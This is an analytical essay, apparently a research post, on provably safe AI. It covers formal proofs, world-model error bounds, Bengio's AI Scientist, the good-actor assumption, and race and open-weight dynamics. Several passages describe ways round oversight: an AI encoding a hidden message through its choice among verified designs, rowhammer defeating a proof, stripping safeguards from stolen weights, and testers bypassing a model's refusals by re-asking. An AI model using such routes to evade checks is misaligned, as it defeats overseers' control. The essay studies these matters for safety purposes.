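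A reader still has to find out what a given Lean file proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends extra tests before anyone trusts Lean code written by AI. Its example is a set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests on it systematically. AI systems can also find faults in the checker. Trail of Bits discovered the bug behind its bogus proof while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, and Lean's maintainers fully fixed it within five days of the report.

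Safety engineers lack the precise, agreed statements that mathematicians can work from. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Everyone agrees on that statement, and Anthropic could use a program to confirm that its version matched the one already in Lean's library. If an agent had written a bad definition partway through, either the final proof would have failed or the error would not have mattered. Nobody has a comparable statement for "this DNA sequence is harmless", and no program can confirm that a model of human biology is accurate.

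### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, makes this the centre of his case. He grants that AI will probably help with proofs, and expects five limitations to remain in the near term:

1. Strong proofs will not cover what AI systems do in the physical world. At best they will cover rough approximations of it, over short periods.
2. There will be no strong proofs about threats that are hard to model, which include most of the worst ones.
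3. The detailed measurements that accurate models need as a starting point will not be available.
4. AI will not transform the writing of models until it is superintelligent, which is too late.
5. People will have to keep inspecting a machine to know that the proof is about that machine.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions. Ammann answered at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which treats Dickson's critique and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive. Ammann claims only that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, even though it may not succeed and would not remove every risk from AI.

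Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer against every permitted input. This guaranteed that the computer would do what its designers intended, but the guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the Martian atmosphere. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

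Ammann accepts that a guarantee is always about a model. But the model can be vague and still true, as with the battery's 0 to 2 degrees of extra heat. This also greatly weakens the point about measurements, because a proof that the battery will stay below 60 degrees needs only a starting range, while a prediction of its exact temperature in an hour would need precise starting data. Ammann also denies that builders must choose between certainty and a rough estimate, since a verifier can prove a bound on a probability.

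Dickson did not invent the stronger claim, since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about what AI provably cannot do and applied this to bioweapons and drones as well as software. Ammann defends a weaker and more plausible claim.

One of Ammann's examples shows that a model can be useful without providing a guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody has certified how large the error in this approximation can be. The example is therefore good evidence that a crude model can support skilled play, but it doesn't establish bounds on the model's error or the robot's behavior.

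Omohundro relies more on physics. He argues that the known laws already describe everything in ordinary human experience, that each branch of engineering has formal models of its own domain, and that researchers have begun to write such models in Lean. Other participants in the exchange answered that nobody derives the freezing of water from the fundamental laws without experiments to guide the approximations. This seems right, and it matters more for a guarantee than whether the laws are complete, because a model calibrated by experiment has an error rate that engineers cannot determine by proof.

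His better argument is that engineers can choose to design systems with a proof in mind, so they don't need to verify an arbitrary program or a brain. He would start with infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets.

One reader objected that protecting a program from the world is much easier than protecting the world from a program. Suppose a program sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a remote database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every machine the program might contact, bugs included. A builder could avoid the problem by letting the program contact only a few machines with known software, but the program would then be much less useful.

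An AI system could also hide something in a design that passes every check. If 1,024 designs meet the specification, the system's choice among them can encode a ten-bit message, or pick out the one design with a feature that nobody thought to forbid. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only provide that solution or decline. Few engineering problems have just one solution, so the fallback of limiting the system's freedom to choose would probably be used more often.

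Ammann expects AI to help write the models themselves by suggesting parts and looking for surprising consequences, while human experts keep the result readable and check it. *Vero* offers some support for this. It let agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this method cannot detect a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong requirements. The record proofs of 2026 don't settle whether AI can help write the models either, because Dickson had conceded the part about proofs.

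A proof may also fail to describe the machine the user is running. Ammann proposes linking the two with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, so this part of the dispute depends less on mathematics than on how well people can secure a chip.

### A virus and a car

Tegmark and Omohundro imagined DNA synthesisers that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson doubts that anyone could supply one. He argues that knowing what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body in detail for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the most advanced simulation he found, from 2022, covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

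Ammann replies that a safety check can address a much easier question, which is whether the virus can get into a human cell. A verifier would model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, and approve the sequence only if no pair lets the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

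The reply refutes the claim that only a full simulation would be enough, but it doesn't yet give anyone a safe synthesiser. The verifier would need a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous pair. The specification also leaves out some harms, because a sequence could code for a toxin, or for something that attacks crops, without helping any virus enter a human cell. Ammann says that the full scheme, which would also store an antibody against each potential threat, is beyond current capabilities.

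Self-driving cars are an easier case. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* builds a guarantee in layers, starting with a verified operating-system kernel and then adding sensors with measured failure rates. The driving follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for not causing accidents. A neural network can do the driving as long as simpler, verified code blocks any action that breaks the rules.

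The theorem establishes only that the car will not *cause* a crash if its sensors are correct and other road users obey the law. It does not cover crashes caused by a lightning strike or by a pedestrian who jumps out where there is no crossing. The designers made the problem tractable by specifying the car's conduct instead of the outcome, much as the law does with human drivers. Engineers could do the same for a DNA synthesiser by proving that it screens every order against a list of known dangers. Such a proof is feasible, but it would not protect the public from dangers missing from the list, just as a passenger can still die in a crash that was someone else's fault.

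Ammann sees similar limits to the method. It suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also does not consider it promising for chatbots, because formally specifying safety for open-ended language seems intractable. This is a large concession, since most people use AI through chatbots. Ammann responds that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage.

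### A small error, many times over

Most of these disagreements are ultimately about how often the world model is wrong. Let e be the highest probability that it is wrong on the next step, given that it has been right so far. If a system is proven safe relative to the model, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a probability of at least (1 − e)^n that it is safe in reality for n steps. The second column below shows this lower bound for 1,000 steps.

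| Chance of model error per step (e) | Probability of 1,000 safe steps is at least | Error-free trial steps needed to support this e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 | about 3 million |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. The true chance may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm. For example, if a battery at 30 degrees heats up by 2.5 degrees more than the model allows, the model is wrong but the battery is undamaged. However, the guarantee cannot rely on errors being harmless.

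The last column is the number of error-free trial steps that would give 95% confidence in each value of e. If the true error rate were e, the chance of seeing no error in k steps would be (1 − e)^k, which falls to 5% when k is about 3/e. So builders who turned to proofs because testing was too weak will still have to test the world model. But measuring how batteries heat up is easier than testing everything a neural network might do, and engineers can reuse the battery model when they replace the network.

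The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an adversary will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, give an example on their book's website, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram might show that a program can never change memory cell 2. In an attack called rowhammer, the program rapidly and repeatedly changes cells 1 and 3, and the electrical disturbance changes cell 2, which lies between them, without the program ever writing to it. Tests of ordinary programs might run for years without showing this effect, yet an attacker can produce it on purpose, so a value of e measured in ordinary use is weak evidence of its value under attack.

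Yudkowsky and Soares think that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that humanity should not hold out for one. They don't ask for certainty, since they see the danger as extreme rather than a small remaining doubt, and they want developers to stop. Their argument is strong against a proof of good behaviour in general, but weaker against a proof that a battery will stay below a given temperature, because the model is simple and engineers can add a safety margin. Engineers can even include rowhammer in a model once someone has discovered it. But a superintelligent system might make such discoveries first, and Ammann sets the method's upper limit at about that point, intending it for systems that cannot find and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

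### Bengio's AI Scientist

If one world model is likely to be wrong, a builder could keep many. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a way to do this that also avoids giving the AI system any goals. In *AI Scientists*, he points out that many theories can fit the same data but predict different outcomes for the same action. A network trained in the usual way may rely on just one of these theories, possibly the wrong one.

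Bengio's AI Scientist would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. It would not plan, act or run experiments, and he compares it to a physicist who only reads. A separate network would learn from the AI Scientist to answer questions by averaging over the theories. Before another AI system acted, this network could estimate the probability that the action would cause major harm, and an operator would reject the action if the estimate was above a small threshold.

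In Bengio's design, only the AI Scientist has no agency. He calls the question-answering network the AI Agent because someone can ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow its advice. A builder who wanted an autonomous system could make one from the same parts.

Averaging risk across theories can still hide a predicted disaster. Suppose three theories, A, B and C, start out equally probable, and the data then shift their probabilities to 90%, 9% and 1%. A and B predict that a certain action is harmless, and C predicts that it will certainly cause a disaster. The average risk is 1%, so an operator with a 2% threshold allows the action, even though it will cause a disaster if C is true.

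The later theorem by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead uses the highest risk under any theory whose share of the probability is at least α. This cut-off must be smaller than δ, the accepted chance of failure, multiplied by the true theory's initial probability. If δ is 5% and each theory starts with a probability of one third, α can be set just under 1.7%. C's share is 1%, so the system then drops C and allows the action. If δ is 1%, α must be below about 0.33%, so the system keeps C, which blocks the action.

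Under the theorem, if C were true, the data would have at most a 5% chance of ever pushing it low enough to be dropped, so dropping C does not prove it false. This 5% covers the whole run, however many steps it has, which is an improvement on an error that builds up with each step. But the threshold for harm still applies to each action separately. If an operator allows 1,000 actions that each carry a risk of 0.001, the chance of avoiding harm can be as low as 0.37, as in the table.

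The theorem requires a list of theories that includes the true one, and the exact posterior probability of each theory on the list. No computer could calculate those probabilities for theories of the whole world, so Bengio would train large neural networks to approximate them. He says the approximation will converge on the right answer as the networks grow and train for longer, but this guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no error bound for any network that someone could build. Someone also has to define "major harm" well enough for the network to predict it, so the specification problem remains.

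### ARIA's change of plan

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK agency ARIA gave up specialised AI in favour of tools for formal modelling and proof. This decision fits the evidence, because general-purpose models find proofs well enough that a public agency has little reason to train its own, while people still need better ways to write models and specifications that others can check. Cybersecurity is also a sensible first application, because a program's environment is largely other software, which engineers can describe exactly. Apart from surprises like rowhammer, a formal model of that environment can therefore be very accurate.

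## The good-actor assumption and the argument built on it

Even if engineers solved every problem in the last section, and any builder who wanted a safety guarantee could have one, other people would be safe only if builders used it well. The good-actor assumption is that everyone able to build powerful AI will build it within the guarantee, with a specification that protects other people.

### Four conditions for every builder

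For the assumption to be true, each builder has to meet four conditions:

1. Adoption: the builder gets a guarantee for every powerful system it builds.
2. Specification: the builder chooses a specification that protects other people as well as the builder.
3. Installation: the builder installs the guarantee honestly, so that the system that runs is the one the proof describes.
4. Upkeep: the guarantee stays in place on every copy of the system for as long as anyone can run it.

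A company that makes battery controllers could break each condition. It could sell a controller with no verifier. It could write a proof that covers damage to the company's own charger but not to the customer's house. It could show a regulator the verified controller and ship a different one. Or it could ship the verified controller and switch the verifier off a year later because customers complained about slow charging.

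The name "good-actor assumption" is slightly misleading, since a well-meaning company might do any of these things. The assumption is about what builders do, and it has to hold for all of them. Suppose 20 groups can build powerful AI, and each has a 99% chance of meeting each of the four conditions. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 meet all four is 0.99^80, or about 45%. (Dijkstra used the same arithmetic for the components of a program.) In reality the chances are not independent, because a law could make every builder comply, and a race could lead them all to drop the guarantee.

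### Five builders who break the assumption

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful person who builds an AI system that would never hurt anyone. The narrator is impressed and decides to build another, but is "dumb and sloppy" and gets the safety part wrong, so everyone dies.

This careless imitator probably fails at adoption, by not seeking a guarantee. An imitator who tries to get one but makes mistakes is better off than the story suggests, because a sound checker rejects a faulty proof, and the imitator would have to ignore the rejection to proceed. But the checker doesn't detect a weak specification. If the specification limits the thermometer's reading instead of the battery's temperature, the proof can still be valid.

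In *Interview with Stuart Russell*, Russell describes a deliberate villain, "Dr. Evil", who wants to take over the world and leaves out any safeguard that gets in the way. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) considers a "genocidal human" who builds an AI system with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. Bengio argues that such people are fairly rare and have generally lacked the means, but that a public recipe for dangerous AI and cheap enough hardware would give them the means. Both villains would deliberately choose not to adopt provably safe AI. Dr. Evil might still want some kind of guarantee, since a would-be ruler has good reason to make sure that the AI system obeys, but its specification would protect only Dr. Evil.

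A thief can break the upkeep condition even if the laboratory that built the system did everything else right. According to *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), anyone with a language model's weights (its trained parameters) can remove most of its safety features with consumer-grade computers and a few hundred dollars. The safeguards of a guaranteed safe system may be even easier to remove. Its design allows the neural network to be untrustworthy because a verifier checks whatever the network proposes. A thief who copies the network without the verifier has no safety features to remove, unless the laboratory also trained the network to be safe.

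Theft is less of a problem for Tegmark's plan to replace neural networks with verified programs, because a stolen program still does only what its code says. But a thief could edit that code, and the network that wrote the program would also be worth stealing.

A state with hostile aims could verify its system, install the guarantee honestly and guard the weights well, fully meeting three of the four conditions and failing only on the specification. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the AI system serves. They define alignment as how far a system acts as its developer intended. If the developer is a totalitarian government that wants mass surveillance, better alignment gives it a more useful tool and lowers the risk that the tool causes the government an accident. Alignment with the developer does reduce misuse when a customer asks a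 company's chatbot for help with a weapon, because the company doesn't want it to help.

The last builder is a well-meaning laboratory that fears losing a race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists AI races separately from malicious use, because competition can push people who intend no harm into deploying unsafe systems. If the laboratory's verifier rejects one proposal in five and a rival has no verifier, the laboratory might loosen the specification or drop some awkward possibilities from the world model. It might keep the verifier for its public products but use an unverified copy of the AI for internal research. It could sincerely believe that each step makes the world safer, because the rival winning would be worse.

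*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies AI risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. Intent matters here because it affects which remedies could work.

| Builder | Most likely failure | Intends harm? | Would a cheaper guarantee help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless imitator | Adoption, or a weak specification | No | Yes |
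| Dr. Evil | Adoption | Yes | No |
| Thief of weights | Upkeep | Often | No |
| Hostile state | Specification | Yes | No, and it might help the state |
| Racing laboratory | Upkeep, or a loosened specification | No | Yes, if speed does not suffer |

Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to get cheaper. Thorough testing has to be paid for again with every new system, they argue, but verifying one more system could cost much less once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist. Lower costs would reduce the temptation to cut corners. They would help the imitator a good deal but the racing laboratory less, because it would still lose the proposals that the verifier rejects.

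### The argument in four premises

A single builder from the table is enough to make the good-actor assumption false. The objection to relying on guarantees can then be put as four premises:

1. A proof covers only the system it is about.
2. People can build powerful AI without one.
3. Someone able to do so will.
4. Such a system can do catastrophic harm even if safe systems exist.

The conclusion is that the guarantee alone does not remove the danger.

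The argument is valid. If people can build powerful AI without a guarantee and someone will, there will be at least one such system. Proofs about other systems do not restrain it, and it can still do catastrophic harm, so the danger remains. Premise 3 is true if there is even one such builder, however responsible the others are. Premise 4 is only that the system *can* do harm, because a system without a proof may turn out to be harmless.

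In premise 2, "without one" has to mean without a guarantee that protects other people. The hostile state's system does have a guarantee, so the argument, read literally, would not cover it.

### Who makes the objection

Some of the best-known statements of the objection come from people who want provable safety. The summary slide in Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* calls provably beneficial AI "possible and desirable", but calls the problems of misuse and overuse "completely unsolved". In a podcast interview, Russell and Woodson (2020) discussed a future of overuse, in which machines look after everything and people lose the incentive to learn how their civilisation works. This could happen even if every builder met all four conditions, so it is not part of the argument about bad actors.

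Three years later, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) urged the US Senate to make developers prove that their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information. He called these proofs "necessary but not sufficient", since a system could satisfy them all and still cause other harm. He also proposed that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. A bad actor who can edit the system can presumably delete that code too, so this remedy depends on upkeep, as the guarantee does. In *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) instead suggests hardware that requires certified software, which would challenge premise 2.

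Bengio, who has proposed his own safe design, wrote that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is unclear how they could stop someone from also building a dangerous one. Dynomight reaches the same conclusion and adds that the obvious ways to stop people (regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware, worldwide surveillance) have little to do with the technical problem and may be harder than solving it. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point briefly when they concede that technical solutions are "not sufficient" unless people implement them globally.

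Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, don't make the good-actor assumption. They count "AGI-enabled malicious humans" among the adversaries that a design must withstand, and say careful behaviour by the leading laboratories is not enough while others can run open-source models on whatever hardware they can get.

Their solution is to require proofs in many places besides the AI system. They consider a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it with drones and publicise the attack with bots. In their proposed infrastructure, the design system would produce only designs that it can prove safe for humans. Data centres would run only certified AI programs, and chip factories would sell only processors that check for this certification. DNA synthesisers and drones would need safety proofs to operate, and accounts would need proof that a human is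 behind them. They say that with these measures, proofs and hardware can "eliminate misuse".

If the hardware checks worked, Dr. Evil would have nowhere to run an unproved system, and premise 2 would be false. But saying they would work is a strong claim about machines that mostly do not exist yet, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe a case in which the checks would fail. They write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government and take over the world. Such a company could presumably decide what the hardware checks for.

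### What a proof covers

Premise 1, that a proof covers only the system it is about, seems too obvious to dispute. Verifying one household's battery controller does not make the unverified charger next door safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that even for the system it covers, a guarantee is conditional on the chosen specification and world model.

However, "the system" can be much larger than one AI. Tegmark and Omohundro define a provably compliant system as hardware, software, a social system or any combination of these that provably meets its specifications. A proof about all the processors in a data centre would cover any program that anyone ran there, including Dr. Evil's. On a smaller scale, Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow already holds for any AI model that acts through the framework, even a hostile one.

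Social systems are harder to include because people can break rules, whereas a program can't run in a way its processor doesn't allow. A proof about a company's voting procedure would therefore need either a world model that allows for fraud and bribery or an assumption that nobody commits them, which would again be an assumption of good actors.

A proof can also hold *against* systems that it doesn't govern. Let a be the verified system and E the set of environments that the world model allows. The proof then has this form:

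for every environment e in E, a meets its specification when it runs in e.

Dr. Evil's AI can be part of e. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. If engineers proved this for a hospital's server, the result would hold against any attacker in the model, however intelligent. Dr. Evil's AI could still trick a nurse into handing over valid credentials, or attack a different hospital.

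Stated more exactly, premise 1 is that a proof restricts only the behaviour of the system it is about, though the proof may hold regardless of what other systems do. The argument still works, because the proof does not restrict what Dr. Evil's AI does elsewhere. But defenders can still answer it in two ways. They can enlarge the verified system until it is hard to run powerful AI outside it, which would undermine premise 2. They can also verify the likely targets until a hostile AI can do little damage, which would undermine premise 4.

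### Why a guarantee can still be worth having

The argument doesn't imply that guarantees are worthless. Suppose ten builders each run a powerful system, and each system without a guarantee has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If none has a guarantee, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If nine of the builders adopt a guarantee that removes the risk from their systems, the chance falls to 5%. All four premises are true in this example, and the guarantee is still very valuable.

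The benefit shrinks if the builder without a guarantee is more dangerous than the rest. Suppose the tenth builder is Dr. Evil, whose system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The nine guarantees then reduce the total risk only from about 68% to 50%. If his system is certain to cause a catastrophe, the guarantees do not reduce the total risk at all. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from builders who would never adopt one.

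A critic who wants to show that guarantees are not worth having needs a further premise, such as that they take too many resources or make something else worse. Guest and colleagues offer several such premises, though they write about alignment work in general. Besides the bad principal problem, alignment work might speed up AI progress more than it improves safeguards, or create a false sense of security that leads governments and companies to neglect other precautions. Microsoft could probably have made an early version of its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned, and Guest and colleagues suggest that its failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the chatbot did little harm and drew attention to the problem. The label "guaranteed safe" seems especially likely to create false security in people who never ask what the guarantee covers.

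They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release earns the developer $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If the release is worth $10 billion to society as a whole and a catastrophe would cost society $1,000 billion, society gains on average only when the chance is below 1%.

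| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer release? | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | $0 |
| 5% | Yes | a loss of $40 billion |
| 0.5% | Yes | a gain of $5 billion |

A partial safety measure can backfire. One that reduced the risk from 20% to 5% would leave society worse off, because the developer would then release a system it would otherwise have withheld. A quantitative guarantee makes this easier to prevent. If the developer has to publish a proved upper bound on the risk, a regulator can reject a bound of 5% and accept one of 0.5%. The regulator would also have to examine the world model, since a developer could get a low bound by leaving out inconvenient possibilities.

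Guest and colleagues still call alignment work extremely valuable, and they expect that institutions can reduce these problems enough to make it highly beneficial. To guard against bad principals, they recommend preventing malicious actors from using very large computing clusters or obtaining powerful models whose safeguards they could remove.

Dalrymple and colleagues also see value in partial success. They think verified sensors, secure remote off-switches and provable limits on where a machine can go may be feasible even if their more ambitious plans are not. These would prevent some accidents regardless of what malicious actors do.

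### Whether the objection is special to proofs

The argument works just as well if "safety training" or "evaluation" replaces "proof" in the four premises. A developer's careful evaluation of its own model doesn't restrain a model that someone else built and never evaluated. Dynomight's essay is about any method of making AI safe.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, rely on similar conditions. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers how a developer might argue that a model has no harmful goals that it would pursue by deception. The paper notes that all such arguments assume that the weights are secure from theft and tampering, and that neither developers nor users later modify the system in a way that undoes its good behaviour. This is the upkeep condition applied to systems without a formal proof. *Safety Cases*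 (2024) treats malicious developers as a separate threat, which a company can address by demonstrating strong internal security.

The incentive to skip safety work is just as general. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that people are tempted to disregard any costly safety measure, "in AI or elsewhere". The objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer another safety technique to proofs, because it applies to that technique too.

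One advantage of proofs against bad actors is that outsiders can check them without trusting the builder. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes. Rival laboratories could likewise agree on a specification and check each other's certificates. A laboratory acting only out of fear of its rival might then feel able to keep its verifier on. But a certificate for one system gives no information about another that the rival has kept secret, so the laboratories would also need a way to detect undisclosed systems.

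The objection also matters more for proofs because some of their supporters promise more. Someone who claims only that evaluations catch many failures doesn't need to assume anything about other builders. Tegmark and Omohundro, who see provable safety as the only path to control, say that if people want to be sure that their AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons, they must impose those requirements and never run a version that does not provably obey them. This is sensible advice for people who want those things, but to protect everyone from people who don't, Tegmark and Omohundro rely on a worldwide hardware standard.

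## Whether someone would build powerful AI without a guarantee

Premise 3, that someone able to build powerful AI without a guarantee will do so, is already true of today's leading models. Their developers release them with evaluations and trained-in safeguards, but without a proof of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe. It is harder to say whether the premise would stay true once guarantees were available and AI could cause a catastrophe. That depends on how many people could build such a system and what they would gain by omitting the guarantee.

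### How far behind the followers are

The easiest way to get a powerful system without a verifier is to download an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

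Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the hacking skills of closed models with those of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

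The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open models from 2026 at 4 to 7 months behind, based on the institute's own hacking tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, though the network had no active defenders. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused to help with narrower hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

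These lags suggest that once a closed model has a dangerous ability, people accountable to no one will have it within a year. Defenders can use the delay to prepare. It would lengthen if the handful of companies that publish their models' weights stopped doing so.

### The falling price of an ability

Some builders would rather train their own system. The computing they need falls every year as algorithms and training data improve. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best guess is that the training computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Chips improve too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year. Suppose it costs $1 billion in computing today to train a system with some dangerous ability. If both trends continued, the cost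 would fall like this:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $340 million | $110 million | $38 million |
| 10 times | $67 million | $4.5 million | $300,000 |
| 50 times | $13 million | $180,000 | $2,400 |

The rate in the bottom row seems unlikely to hold for three years in a row, and the cost estimate excludes staff and data. But at the rate in the middle row, a well-funded criminal group could afford to build the system about two years after the largest companies could.

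The estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks go out of date before anyone can follow a trend for long. Some gains may also be larger for builders who already have a lot of computing power. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 in small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, a small builder would gain less than the table suggests.

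Better data, by contrast, helps followers, because they can get it from leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities for 3% of the computation. Someone has to build the strong model first, so distillation helps developers catch up but not lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, looked only at the model that used the least computation to reach each level of ability. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a rate above the top of Epoch AI's range.

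GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025 and scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

### Stealing or copying a model

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND, an American research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a company protects its weights. According to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the Financial Times reported on December 4 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. That may be enough against criminals but not against a capable state's hackers. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that RAND had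 made the assessments without access to its systems. However, Mehta notes that Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers.

This is evidence that a state could steal the weights, but it doesn't show that one has. Copying by distillation is better documented. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a warning from three US agencies that six Chinese companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation only requires the model's answers, so even perfect security around the weights would not prevent it.

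### What a guarantee costs its builder

A builder who could have a guarantee might still forgo it. The biggest drawback is probably delay. If verification took the leading company three months, the best open-weight model would have almost caught up by the time the company released its own, based on Raschka's figure of 93 days.

Requiring safety can also reduce performance, because safe AI systems are a subset of all AI systems, and the best of them can at most equal the best system overall. dynomight observes that people who expect no loss are hoping that the two happen to be equally capable. Finally, somebody has to pay for the world model, the specification and the computing that checks them.

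Competition can make these costs decisive even for a company that would prefer to be careful. Suppose two laboratories are racing for a prize worth 100 units, which they split equally if they finish together. A laboratory that verifies its system loses to one that doesn't. Each unverified system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost each laboratory 200 units. The average result for the first laboratory is then:

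| | Rival verifies | Rival skips verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory verifies** | 50 | −20 |
| **Laboratory skips verification** | 80 | 12 |

Whatever the rival does, the laboratory does better by skipping verification. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and each gets 12, although each would have got 50 if both had verified.

The result depends on how much a catastrophe would cost the laboratories. If each expected a catastrophe to cost it more than about 560 units, instead of 200, verifying would be better whatever the rival did. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and the public would bear the rest of the loss. A company might also underestimate the 10% risk, particularly if it believes its engineers are more careful than other people's.

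### Do companies slow down?

Companies do sometimes give up speed for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic alone did not pause, it would probably be first to reach artificial general intelligence. This is an outsider's opinion, but it follows the same reasoning as the table.

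On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay, so it is good evidence against the view that a leading company will never give up time for safety.

The effect on everyone else is much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference.

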